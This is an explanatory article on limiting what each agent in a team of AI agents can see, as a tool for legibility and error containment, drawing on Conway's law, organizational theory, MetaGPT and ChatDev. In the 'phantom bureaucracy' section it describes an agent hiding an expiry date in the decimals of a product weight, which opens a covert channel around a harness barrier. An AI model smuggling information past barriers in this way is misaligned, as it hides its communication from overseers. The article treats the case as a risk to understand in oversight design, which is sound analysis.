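# Limiting what each AI agent in a team can see, as a means of oversight

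## Agent teams and the idea of limiting who sees what

A team of AI agents is a group of language models that work on one task in different roles and pass their results to one another. The software that runs the team can let every agent read everything the others produce, or it can show each agent only part of it, much as a company limits what its employees see through reporting lines, written handoffs and reviews. These restrictions may make it easier for the people overseeing the team to follow what it did, and they may keep one agent's mistake from reaching the others. The drawback is that an agent cannot use information it never received.

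### Agents, contexts and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, instructions and tools (for editing files or running programs, say) and lets it act over many steps, with the result of each action feeding into the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a model plus software scaffolding. This scaffolding, usually called the harness, surrounds the models and starts agents, routes their messages and sets their permissions.

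An agent's context is the text it has available when it acts, including its instructions, messages from other agents, files it has opened and the output of commands it has run. Training gives the agent general knowledge, but the context is its only source of information about the current job. If a customer's email never reaches the context, even a very capable model will not follow it. Whoever configures the harness therefore has a good deal of control over what each agent can know.

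In an agent team, several agents hold different roles, exchange messages and work towards one goal. One of them is often an orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. The instruction it writes for another agent is called a brief, and a handoff is the point at which work or information passes between agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a sub-agent runs in a separate loop with a fresh context, pursues its goal and reports back (Willison, 2025). So an agent starts with almost none of the information the other agents have. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a computer network, where each machine has its own memory and none has a view of the whole. Agents share all their information only if someone builds the team that way.

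Most developers still used only one agent in the spring of 2026. Of the 1,100 people who answered the late-April survey in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 68% used a single agent, 17% used several specialized agents, and 16% used overlapping or coordinated agents. The share using teams is probably higher by late 2026, since agent use is growing fast. In Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026), 81% of 554 agent users ran agents daily, up from 47% a year before.

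### One team, two arrangements

Suppose an online shop uses six agents to build a website feature that lets customers request refunds. A manager acts as the orchestrator, and an architect designs the feature. Coder A writes the part that calculates and pays the refund, and coder B writes the page that the customer sees. A tester writes and runs tests, and a reviewer reads the finished code and either approves it or sends it back.

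Under full sharing, every agent can read everything the others produce. The harness might store all plans, drafts, messages and test results in one common log and one common folder. If coder B needs to know how coder A stores an amount of money, coder B can look it up. The tester can read the coders' whole discussion before writing any tests.

The other arrangement is a reporting line. The manager sends the architect a brief. The architect works out a design and writes each of the two coders a ticket, which is a short work order. Each coder sees its own ticket and the files that the ticket concerns. The coders return finished code to the architect, who passes it to the manager. The manager sends it to the tester, along with the shop's original requirements, and then to the reviewer. Nothing reaches the website until the reviewer approves it. A point that work cannot pass without a named reviewer's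 approval is called a stage gate. The hierarchy has three levels, or tiers: the manager on top, then the architect, tester and reviewer, then the coders.

A channel is any permitted route by which information passes from one agent to another, such as a direct message, a ticket or a shared file. The pattern of channels is the team's topology. Common topologies are a chain, a tree, a hub with spokes, and all-to-all. The choice of topology may affect what the team builds as well as how it works, if Conway's law (that organizations build systems that mirror their own communication structure) also applies to agents.

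### Counting the channels

Under full sharing, each of n agents can exchange information with the n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 two-way channels. In a tree, every agent except the one at the top has exactly one superior, which gives n − 1 channels. The six-agent refund team has 15 channels under full sharing and 5 under the reporting line. For twenty agents, the figures are 190 and 19. Full sharing has n/2 times as many channels as a tree, so the gap widens as the team grows.

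Mistakes can travel along any channel, so a person reconstructing what happened has to look at each one. Suppose the tester is working from a wrong number that began with coder A. In the tree, the number can only have gone up to the architect, on to the manager, and down to the tester. Under full sharing, it could have gone directly or through any number of the other four agents in any order, which gives 65 possible routes even if it never passed through the same agent twice. A tree also has places where one check can cover a lot of work. All the refund team's code crosses the channel between the architect and the manager, so it can all be checked there.

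A stage gate also deliberately restores a bottleneck that is lost when agents replace human programmers. Mario Zechner, a developer of agent software quoted in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Willison, 2026), points out that one person can introduce only so many errors in a day, while a large group of orchestrated agents has no such limit.

The count is a crude measure because it doesn't measure how much passes through each channel. Five channels full of long reports may take more reading than fifteen with one line each. A common log connects all fifteen pairs but gives a person a single place to look. Real teams also take shortcuts. If both coders may hand their code straight to the tester, the tree of five channels becomes a network of seven. A team with few channels also depends heavily on the agents those channels run through. Mieczkowski and colleagues predict that a central coordinator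 will reduce both messages and conflicting edits, but that one slow agent can then delay everyone.

### Two aims that can conflict

An overseer may restrict channels between agents to improve legibility, which is how well a person can reconstruct from the record what a team did, why, and which agent was responsible. Safety proposals from 2020 to 2023 already suggested building AI systems from parts whose exchanges people could read. An overseer may also restrict channels to improve error containment, which is how far a mistake by one agent is kept from other agents and from the final result. These are separate goals, even though both could be called "control", because a single restriction can help with one and hurt the other.

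Say the shop allows refunds within 30 days, and coder A misreads this as 14. Under full sharing, coder A's note about a 14-day limit goes into the common log, and coder B copies the number onto the customer's page. The tester also reads the log and writes a test that expects 14, so the reviewer finds that the code, page and test all agree. Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They list two failure modes that fit this example: cascading failures, where one agent's error spreads through the network, and conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking independently.

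Under the reporting line, the tester has never seen coder A's note. It works from the shop's requirements, which give 30 days, so the test fails and the mistake is contained. But then a person wants to know where the 14 came from. The failed test is in the tester's record and the number is in the code, but the reasoning behind it was in coder A's context, and the harness may have kept only a short summary of that when coder A finished. The common log would have shown where the number first appeared and every agent that copied it.

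Limiting what agents see can also make a project easier for a person to follow but errors harder for the agents to catch. If the harness routes every message through the manager, which restates each one in a single numbered log, a person can read the whole project in order. But if the manager mistakenly writes 14 instead of 30, every agent, including the tester, receives 14 and has no second source to compare it with.

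The first of these conflicts is avoidable because containment depends on what the agents can read, while legibility depends on what people can read. For example, a harness can hide coder A's notes from the tester but store them for a human investigator. Full sharing among agents also does little for legibility if a twenty-agent team produces a log longer than anyone will read.

### Restrictions that have nothing to do with oversight

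Developers already restrict what agents see, mostly because of cost and technical limits. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Users generally pay by the token, and each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Models also tend to perform worse with long contexts, well before the window is full. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an account of one such team at work, describes how the orchestrator suggested checking on the running agents and the user agreed. The tool it used put one agent's full raw transcript into the orchestrator's context, adding tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output. A harness that returned only a summary would have saved money and attention, though people probably wouldn't have considered it a safety measure.

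Practitioners often mix the two motives. *Org Chart as Context Decomposition*, by the developer behind gatherdev, describes keeping health data from an agent that acts as chief operating officer because the agent *shouldn't* see them. The next paragraph recommends narrow scopes because overloaded models become less capable.

If tokens were free and context windows unlimited, restrictions meant to save tokens would be unnecessary, but those meant for oversight would still be needed. For example, coder B does not receive coder A's long test output because it would waste space, whereas the tester does not receive the coders' notes because they would spoil its independence. Oversight restrictions also need stronger enforcement. Little harm is done if coder B opens a file that was left out to save tokens, but an oversight restriction has to hold when an agent would find it useful to get around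 it. In both cases, a missing fact does the same damage whatever the reason for leaving it out. Experience with token-saving designs is therefore good evidence about the effects of lost information, but weak evidence about whether a barrier holds.

### The case for full sharing

The best-known argument against dividing up context is "Don't Build Multi-Agents", an essay published in June 2025 by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes and sells the coding agent Devin. The essay rests on two principles, which *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) reproduces. The first is that agents should share context, including full traces (the complete record of what an agent read and did) and not just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

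In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan retells his example of agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds a background that looks like a Mario game, another builds a bird that fits neither game, and the orchestrator has to combine them. Floyd notes in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that showing both agents the full original request also fails, though less obviously. Both agents then know what the user wants, but neither can see what the other is deciding as they work.

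The refund team is exposed to this problem. The architect's tickets mention a "refund amount" but don't specify the unit. Coder A stores the amount in cents, coder B displays the stored number as dollars, and a customer who is owed $20 reads that $2,000 is on its way. Both coders followed their tickets. Every brief leaves something out, and the architect could not have known beforehand which omission would matter. With full sharing, coder B could have seen coder A's choice as soon as coder A made it.

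Yan's remedy was to run agents one after another, each with the complete history of those before it. That removes the conflicts, but on a long task the history outgrows the model's context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history and keep what matters. This somewhat weakens the case for full sharing, because on a long enough task sharing becomes selective anyway, and the compression model determines what the next agent sees.

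In April 2026 Yan revised his position, writing on Cognition's blog that "a narrower class works", in which extra agents contribute intelligence while "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that the extra agents advise but do not make changes in parallel. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the revised essay, Cognition still wants agents to share as much context as possible, except that its reviewing agent deliberately receives none of the coder's context. The reviewer works backwards from the changed code and finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, 58% of them severe. Cognition attributes this partly to the model being sharper with a short context and partly to the reviewer being free to question the user's instructions because it hasn't been given them. The coder, which does know the instructions, then decides which findings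 to act on. The figures show that the review is useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from the clean context, since a reviewer with the full history might have caught many of the same bugs.

The original objection also still stands. The open problems ZenML reports include how an agent under a manager can pass on a discovery that ought to change its siblings' work. If coder A finds that the shop's database holds no delivery dates, coder B's page has to change, but under the reporting line that happens only if the architect notices that the discovery matters to coder B. How often such things happen will vary with the task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that teams bring large gains only where the parts of a task need little shared context. Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant work can be divided that way, but calls the actual fraction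 an open problem.

So the case for restriction needs more than an analogy with companies. How much information is lost when one agent briefs another, and how often does the missing information matter? If the refund rule is split between two tickets, will any agent notice that the combined code breaks it? The tester that caught the 14-day mistake had a restricted context, but it was also a second agent and had the original requirements. An experiment would have to vary these separately to show which of them helped it catch the mistake. Errors have fewer routes to travel in a tree, but those that start at the top may do enough damage to cancel the gain. Would one agent with everything in its context have built a better refund page for less money? And would a person trying to find out why a customer was refused on day 20 get the right answer sooner from the tickets and approvals than from the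 common log?

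## Conway's law and what organizational theory predicts

Theorists have written since the 1950s about how the choice between open communication and reporting lines affects companies. In their best-known claim, Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that an organization that designs a system will produce a design that copies the organization's own communication structure. If the same holds for agents, whoever sets a team's communication channels also partly determines the design of what the team builds.

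### Conway's argument

Melvin Conway, a programmer, used "design" to mean any work that makes a whole out of diverse parts, including a weapon specification or a policy recommendation. He argued that dividing the work requires a rough idea of what the parts will be, and that this first idea determines who works on what. Each later delegation narrows what one person looks into and rules out every design that would need a conversation between two people who now have no way to talk to each other. Conway concluded that no design group can be "both organized and unbiased."

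Two parts work together only if their designers agreed on an interface, meaning what one part sends, in what form, and what it gets back. A person who designs both parts can settle this alone, and designers whose parts never interact have nothing to negotiate. So the interfaces in the finished product match the lines of communication between its designers.

Conway's evidence was a few anecdotes. In one, a research organization assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. Conway admitted in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. If two designers have "negotiated" whenever their parts fit, no observation could contradict the law.

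Conway argued that even a moderately small organization has to restrict communication so that people can get work done, because the number of possible channels grows so quickly with the number of people. In a military-style organization chart, each person has one superior and at most about seven subordinates. If people talk only along the chart's lines, they will build a system that looks like the chart.

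### The graph version

A system can be drawn as a graph with a node for each part and an edge between any two parts that interact, and its organization as a graph with a node for each designer and an edge for each channel between designers. The function f maps each part to its designer. Under Conway's law, whenever parts x and y share an edge in the system, f(x) and f(y) share an edge in the organization. A map that preserves edges in this way is called a homomorphism.

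Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conway's Law, Revised from a Mathematical Viewpoint* that the strict definition excludes the common case where one programmer writes two parts that interact. The edge between those parts would have to map to an edge from the programmer to herself, and the organization's graph has no such edges. They therefore use a weaker map, which allows an edge to map to a single node. It requires that for every edge between x and y, either the same designer is responsible for both, so that f(x) = f(y), or the two designers have a channel.

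The refund feature has one obvious dependency, because coder B's page needs an amount that coder A's code calculates. Under the reporting line, the two coders have no channel between them, so the team's communication structure doesn't match the structure of the software.

The team can drop the connection, so that the page shows no amount. Matsutani and colleagues call such a design truncated. The architect can instead define a third part, such as a refund record that holds the amount in cents. The calculation writes to the record and the page reads from it, so both new connections follow existing channels, and the product has a hub where the team has one. The manager can also give both parts to one coder, so that the connection falls within that coder's work.

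Or the coders can build the connection without agreeing on it. That is how a customer who was owed $20 read that $2,000 was on its way. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) call such connections latent dependencies. The parts depend on each other, but nobody has negotiated how, so the system may break down.

With full sharing, all 15 pairs of agents have a channel, so any assignment of parts to agents passes the test. Matsutani and colleagues show that a large enough organization in which everyone talks to everyone can accommodate any system, if we ignore mental load and needless communication. A single agent that does everything also passes. Conway's law therefore makes a prediction about the shape of the product only for teams with some channels missing.

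Conway's law might help an overseer of such a team in two ways. Each interface in the product corresponds to a communication channel between agents, so an overseer can find out why the page expects amounts in cents by reading the architect's tickets to the two coders. Mistakes can also spread from one part to another only through the product's few interfaces. Both benefits disappear if the product contains latent dependencies, because nobody knows where to look for those.

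### Choosing the channels to get the product

An organization can also use the law in reverse, by choosing the product's structure first and then arranging the people to match. Matsutani and colleagues call this Conway's inverse problem, and Matthew Skelton and Manuel Pais built a popular management method, team topologies, around it.

Suppose the shop expects to change its payment provider next year and doesn't want to rewrite the customer's page when it does. The harness can keep the payment code out of coder B's context and show coder B only the refund record. Coder B then cannot make the page depend on a quirk of the current provider, because it hasn't seen any. Under full sharing, coder B might create such a dependency by accident, and the page would work until the shop changed providers.

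This requires knowing in advance which parts should be independent. Conway advised managers to organize a design effort around the need for communication, but he saw that this need depends on the current design, and that the first design is almost never the best. Colfer and Baldwin warn that people who divide a system too early miss dependencies that only appear later. For example, nobody drew an edge between the shop's database and the wording of the page until coder A ran into the missing delivery dates.

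### Theories of restriction

The computer scientist David Parnas gave the most direct defence of hiding information, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He compared two ways of dividing a small program that builds an index. In the first, each module handled a processing step, and every module depended on how the program stored its lines of text. In the second, only one module depended on the storage format, and the others got what they needed through it. Changing the format meant changing every module in the first version but only one in the second. Parnas applied this to the programmers as well as the code. As *Architectures, Coordination, and Distance* (1999) recounts, he defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram."

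Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 project, disagreed with Parnas. He wanted every programmer to see all of the project's documents, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he warned that relying on perfect hiding would lead to disaster, because a project needs some way to expose errors at the interfaces. In the 1995 edition he wrote that Parnas had been right. If Parnas's reasoning carries over to agent teams, a person can study a team's product one module at a time, and a bad decision inside one module won't affect the others, though one about an interface will still affect everyone who uses it.

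Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, reached a similar view from studying complex systems in general. Colfer and Baldwin retell his parable of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Tempus builds each watch in one go and has to start again whenever someone interrupts him. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten parts, so when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on. If a watch has 1,000 parts and there is a 1% risk of interruption as each part is added, Tempus finishes a watch in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts (0.99^1000), while Hora completes 90% of the subassemblies he starts (0.99^10). Approving finished pieces of code at a stage gate has the same advantage, since an error found later sends the work back only to the last approved piece.

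Simon called systems nearly decomposable when the links inside each subsystem are strong and those between subsystems are weak, though not absent. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a longer one the others affect it only through their overall results. This makes a system easier to understand, because an observer can follow one subsystem without knowing the details of the rest. It also suggests that an agent's error will show first in its own part. But a weak link can still do harm, as when leaving out the one word "cents" multiplied a refund by a hundred.

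James March and Simon described the main drawback of restricting information in *Organizations* (1958). People who examine evidence usually pass on their conclusions without the evidence, a process they called uncertainty absorption. Suppose coder A reads an ambiguous policy, decides that it means 14 days, and reports "refund window: 14 days." The architect can check whether the number agrees with other messages but can't judge whether coder A read the policy correctly, and the manager sees no sign that there was any doubt. The record is shorter and easier to read, but it omits the reason for the decision. Errors seem more credible as they are passed along, and the agent closest to the evidence has the most influence over everyone else. The obvious remedies are to attach the evidence to the conclusion or to let someone downstream examine it separately.

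Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974) describes hierarchies in which rules deal with routine cases and workers refer exceptions upward to managers with a wider view. The more uncertain the task, the more exceptions there are, until the managers can't process them all. An organization can then make its units more self-contained, improve the flow of information up the hierarchy, or let people in different branches talk directly. It can also accept slower or worse work, which is what happens by default if it does none of the others.

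On Galbraith's account, a reporting line suits an overseer while the work is predictable, because people know where to find each decision and exceptions reach an agent that can handle them. On unfamiliar work, the architect's context fills with questions and it misses mistakes. A direct channel between the two coders would reduce that load but would add a sixth channel to watch. The sociologist James Thompson would probably have included that channel from the start. As Colfer and Baldwin summarize him, he wanted the workers who depend on each other most to form a group, with the hierarchy above them settling conflicts.

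### Evidence from human organizations

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, looked for programs that do the same job but come from very different organizations. Some came from open-source communities, whose volunteers work in many places with no formal authority over one another. The others came from smaller, mostly commercial teams, whose members tend to work together full-time at one site. If Conway was right, the loosely connected volunteers should write more modular code.

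The researchers recorded which source files call functions in which other files, then followed the chains. If file A uses C and C uses E, a change to E may affect A. The propagation cost is the average share of all files that a change to one file could reach, including the file itself. In their six-file example there are 36 ordered pairs, and a change can travel along 15 of them, so the propagation cost is 42%. The real programs differed widely:

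| Type of program | Open-source community | Tightly knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processing | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The open-source program was more modular for all five types, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. In the spreadsheet pair, it had denser dependencies (1.6% of possible links against 1.4%) but a much lower propagation cost. So the pattern of links mattered more than their number, which is a reason not to judge an agent team by its number of channels alone.

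The comparison doesn't establish that communication caused the difference. Commercial firms rarely show their code, so MacCormack and colleagues had to use some stand-ins, such as the first public release of a formerly commercial program. They also included only large, successful open-source projects. Some developers believe that open-source work can succeed only if the code is modular from the start. If so, the volunteers' structure would result from the design.

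Studies of firms mostly support Conway's law, but studies of open collaborative projects often don't. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of whether ties between people match dependencies in the work. Of the studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported the match, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. Of the studies of open collaborative projects, 56% did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let these groups coordinate in new ways. A team of agents working in one shared repository may be more like such a project than a firm, because the agents can learn about each other's work from the files. If a harness blocks messages but leaves every file readable, the agents have more channels between them than the harness's diagram shows.

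The match also becomes a disadvantage when technology changes. In the photolithography industry, whose machines print circuits onto chips, a new firm took the lead with each generation of equipment because the established firms had organized themselves around the old design. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap and recommend that firms in fast-moving industries know about more than they make. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis*, a study of 100 components at three air-conditioning firms, likewise found that stability mattered, with suppliers of loosely coupled components sharing less information where the product's architecture was stable. For the refund team, this suggests letting the architect read all of both coders' work even if the coders can't read each other's.

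It is less clear whether any of this affects the number of defects. Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili studied Windows Vista in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), using eight organizational measures. These included how many engineers had edited a component, how many of those engineers had since left, and how widely the work was spread across the company. Of the components flagged as failure-prone using these measures, 86% were in fact failure-prone, and 84% of all failure-prone components were flagged. Measures of the code itself, such as complexity, were less accurate predictors.

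Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, tested Conway's reasoning more directly and found almost no support for it. They studied 25 open-source projects in three-month windows. Whenever two developers edited the same file, or two files that depended on each other, the researchers checked whether those developers had also exchanged messages on a mailing list or issue tracker. The patterns of matches and mismatches were both far from random, but neither was consistently related to the number of bugs or the amount of rewritten code. In some windows, projects had more bugs when communication matched the code more closely. Only file size and the number of developers were consistent predictors.

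The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nagappan's team counted the engineers on each component, and Mauerer and colleagues also found that the number of developers mattered. Neither study shows that a missing conversation between the right two people causes defects. Mauerer and colleagues' result is also weak evidence about barriers, because anyone on those open-source projects could read the public mailing lists and the code. Two developers who never exchanged a message might still have known what the other was doing, whereas coder B has no such access.

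### Agents as members of an organization

Some of this theory doesn't transfer well to AI agents because it depends on human motives, and agents have no careers to protect. Conway blamed bloated designs on managers who gain prestige from larger budgets and fear blame if they miss a deadline without having used all their staff. Established firms fall into the mirroring trap partly because people and routines are slow to change, while a developer can rearrange an agent team by editing a configuration file. This gives agent teams the flexibility Conway wanted, as long as someone notices when the design needs a different team structure.

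The central step in Conway's argument applies to any designers, human or not. If two parts have to fit, the information about how they fit has to reach both designers. The law might bind agents even more tightly than people, who chat at lunch and remember earlier projects, because an agent that starts each session with an empty context has only the information the harness provides. Using copies of one model weakens the constraint, since the copies share the same training. If both store money in cents by default, their parts will fit although neither was told anything. But they may also misread the refund policy in the same way, in which case their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

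Direct tests with agents are still rare. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a framework in which a developer can change an agent's organizational role without changing the procedure that combines the agents' work. They borrowed a management scheme that names one person accountable for each result, and moved that label from agent to agent. Moving the label affected the results only when the procedure sent the finished work through the accountable agent, and then only because a different model ended up doing the work. The best place for the label also flipped between model families, so a developer can't assume that a company's organization chart will suit the next model. The samples were small, but the finding fits Conway's law in that a formal role mattered only when it came with a communication channel.

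Conway's law would be much easier to test with agents than with companies. MacCormack and colleagues had to search for pairs of programs that happened to match. A developer could instead give the same requirements to the same models under full sharing and under a reporting line, repeat this a few hundred times, and compare the propagation costs of the code.

### The "phantom bureaucracy"

The sharpest objection to organizing agents like companies is that company structures were made for human limits, which agents don't share. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that reporting lines and information hiding exist mainly because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A language model can take in far more but has no lasting memory of its own. They think hiding information from a model saves little effort and leaves it to guess what is missing.

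Wang and colleagues describe a user sending a vague request to agents cast as the staff of a software company, as in the framework ChatDev. The product manager agent invents a specification to fill the gaps. A human developer would remember earlier decisions and object, but the developer agent has no such memory, so it builds to the specification. The testing agent then confirms that the code matches, and the team ships "a beautifully engineered delusion." Wang and colleagues call this a phantom bureaucracy because it has the roles of an institution without its knowledge. They propose letting every agent see the whole codebase and guiding the agents with signals stored in it, such as a warning on files that many other files depend on.

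Wang and colleagues invented the scenario as an illustration and ran no experiment. It is still plausible, and March and Simon's theory explains it. The product manager absorbed all the uncertainty, and no later agent saw the original request. But the scenario then illustrates only the effect of one missing channel, from the original request to the later agents. The refund team's tester receives the shop's own requirements, so it can catch a specification that contradicts them. If the request is too vague to settle the matter, someone has to ask the user, because full sharing would only give every agent the same invented specification and the same vague request.

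A team's memory also doesn't have to depend on its hierarchy. A harness can store past decisions in files and show each agent the ones that concern its work. Wang and colleagues want to keep the team's memory in the codebase, and a team with reporting lines could do the same. They also overestimate how easily a model can take in everything. They acknowledge that a model's use of its context can deteriorate, so Parnas's advice has some value for agents too.

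Their biggest concessions are about oversight. They write that company-like roles help people interpret the work and hold someone accountable for it. Under their alternative, people could not review the code line by line and would depend on other AI models to explain the state of the codebase. They also accept that signals that only steer agents are too weak for medical devices, financial ledgers or aviation, where some boundaries must be impossible to cross. These concessions give an overseer who wants to understand and contain what agents do good reason to keep the hierarchy.

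Another of their examples is harder to answer. An agent manages perishable food through an interface that hides the expiry date, so it stores the date in the last decimals of the product's weight, changing 1.25 kg to 1.250001719842 kg. A later agent rounds the weight and destroys the information without knowing it was there. This case is invented too, but an agent that needs a hidden fact to finish its task has a real incentive to look for a way around the barrier. If it finds one, the system has a communication channel that is missing from the overseer's diagrams and that no reviewer is watching.

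## How a harness enforces the channels

Some harnesses make it impossible for an agent to get information that is hidden from it, while others only tell the agent not to. An agent that needs the information could still get it if an instruction is the only barrier. A diagram of the team can look the same in both cases.

### The visibility table

Whoever configures a team has to decide, for every pair of agents, what each may read of the other's output. Reading runs one way (the tester can read coder A's code while coder A never sees the tests), so n agents require n(n − 1) decisions. The refund team needs 30. Under the reporting line they come out as follows, with readers in the rows and writers in the columns:

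| Reader | Manager | Architect | Coder A | Coder B | Tester | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | (own) | design and report | finished code | finished code | test results | verdict |
| Architect | brief | (own) | finished code | finished code | nothing | nothing |
| Coder A | nothing | its ticket | (own) | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Coder B | nothing | its ticket | nothing | (own) | nothing | nothing |
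| Tester | brief with the shop's requirements | nothing | finished code | finished code | (own) | nothing |
| Reviewer | brief | nothing | finished code | finished code | nothing | (own) |

Sixteen of the 30 cells have an entry, whereas under full sharing all 30 would contain "everything". Ten of the entries come from the tree's five channels, since each runs in both directions. The other six exist because the architect and the manager forward the coders' finished code, so counting channels understates how much the agents can read.

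The wording of each cell matters too, since the tester would see coder A's note about 14 days if the cell said "everything" instead of "finished code". The table covers only each agent's own output, so it can't stop another agent from repeating a fact it learned from that output. For example, if the architect learns from coder A that amounts are in cents, it may put that in coder B's next ticket, which would be welcome in this case. An overseer can also add a row for people, with "everything" in every cell.

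### MetaGPT: documents in a common pool

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) built MetaGPT, an early agent team modelled on a software company. Its agents follow standard operating procedures that fix who produces which document and in what order. The five roles are product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance (QA) engineer.

Suppose the shop had given MetaGPT its request for a refund feature. The product manager analyses the request and writes a document with short descriptions of what customers want to do and a list of requirements. The architect turns this into a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between the parts and a diagram of how the parts call one another. The project manager divides the design into tasks. The engineer writes the code, then writes and runs small tests on it. If a test fails, the engineer compares the code with the requirements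 and the design and tries again, up to three times. The QA engineer then writes further tests.

The agents publish these documents in a shared message pool. Each role subscribes to the kinds of message it needs, and an agent starts work only when every document it depends on has arrived. The architect, for example, mainly follows the product manager's documents and can ignore the QA engineer's. Hong and colleagues chose this design for efficiency, because one-to-one messages make the network of channels too complicated and sending everything to everyone overloads the agents. But the subscriptions determine only what an agent receives without asking. Any agent can still fetch any message from the pool, so a visibility table for MetaGPT would have "everything" in every cell. Subscriptions are enough to save tokens, but they would not stop a tester from looking up a coder's notes.

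The fixed document formats also restrict what agents can tell each other. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little at each retelling. A form with set fields leaves less room for such changes, and it can force an agent to state something it would otherwise omit. For instance, a field for the currency unit would have prevented the hundredfold refund. But a form excludes anything it has no field for, such as the product manager's doubt about whether the shop meant 14 days or 30.

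### ChatDev: a chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organizes a similar company as a chain of conversations, each between two agents. The chain has three phases (design, coding and testing), divided into five subtasks. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. The pair stops when two rounds of revision leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

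Agents in executive roles would first settle the design of the refund feature. A programmer would then write the code and, in a separate conversation, fill in the placeholders it had left. A reviewer would read the code and discuss changes with the programmer, and a tester would run it and report the errors.

The harness passes on only the solution that each pair agrees on. It keeps the dialogue in a short-term memory that lasts for one phase, and it starts the next phase with a new prompt and the solutions from all earlier phases. If the programmer and the reviewer spend six rounds discussing whether a customer can still get a refund on day 30 itself, the tester sees only the resulting code. Qian and colleagues explained that the models of the time couldn't hold the whole history and that too much information would distract the agents. Context windows have since grown a great deal, which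 weakens the first reason more than the second. Qian and colleagues also present the chain as transparent, since a person can examine each intermediate solution. This helps the person find the step where an error entered, but they would also need the dialogue to learn why it entered.

In ChatDev, the agent that receives instructions can also reverse the roles before answering and ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library. Most handoffs in MetaGPT run in one direction, so an engineer agent with an incomplete design has to search the pool or guess.

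The two studies don't settle whether agents should exchange documents or talk, because each group used its own tasks and measure and found its own framework better. Hong and colleagues rated how well the programs ran on a scale from 1 to 4, and MetaGPT scored 3.75 against ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's.

### Development rituals as channels

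Human programmers organize their work through rituals such as stand-ups (short progress meetings) and sprints (fixed periods with an agreed set of tasks). They also use these rituals to keep up morale or put pressure on latecomers. For agents with separate contexts, a ritual is mostly a rule about what information passes between them and when.

| Ritual | What it moves | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
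| Specification | The requirements, from the agent that read the request to those that build | The request's own wording and its reader's doubts |
| Stand-up | Progress and obstacles, to the manager or the whole team | The details of the work |
| Sprint | A fixed set of tasks, to the agents that will do them | New requests and discoveries, until the next sprint |
| Code review | Finished code to the reviewer, objections to the coder | The coder's reasoning, if the reviewer receives only code |
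| Retrospective | Lessons from a finished job, to later jobs | Most of the evidence behind the lessons |

Withholding information is optional in most of these cases. A specification can include the customer's original email, for example. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes separate agents that sort feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report status. Their roles restrict what they do much more than what they see. The agents work in threads that they share with the company's staff, so a reader who doubts a status report can look at the work behind it.

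The MetaGPT study includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what they contributed. An engineer working alone scored 1.0 out of 4, and people had to correct its code ten times on average. Adding a product manager to write the specification raised the score to 2.0 and reduced the corrections to 6.5. All four roles together scored 4.0 with 2.5 corrections, and the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. The architect's design added half a point without a project manager and two points with one, so it seems to have helped most when another agent divided it into tasks, although the experiment used few test problems. Each removal also took away an agent, a document and a round of model work together, so the same gain might have come from letting the engineer write its own specification first.

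Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev's chain at different points instead. Their overall score multiplies the share of programs without placeholders, the share that run, and a measure of how closely the code matches the request:

| Last step performed | No placeholders | Programs that run | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 41% | 77% | 0.25 |
| Completing code | 63% | 74% | 0.37 |
| Code review | 58% | 81% | 0.37 |
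| Testing | 56% | 88% | 0.40 |

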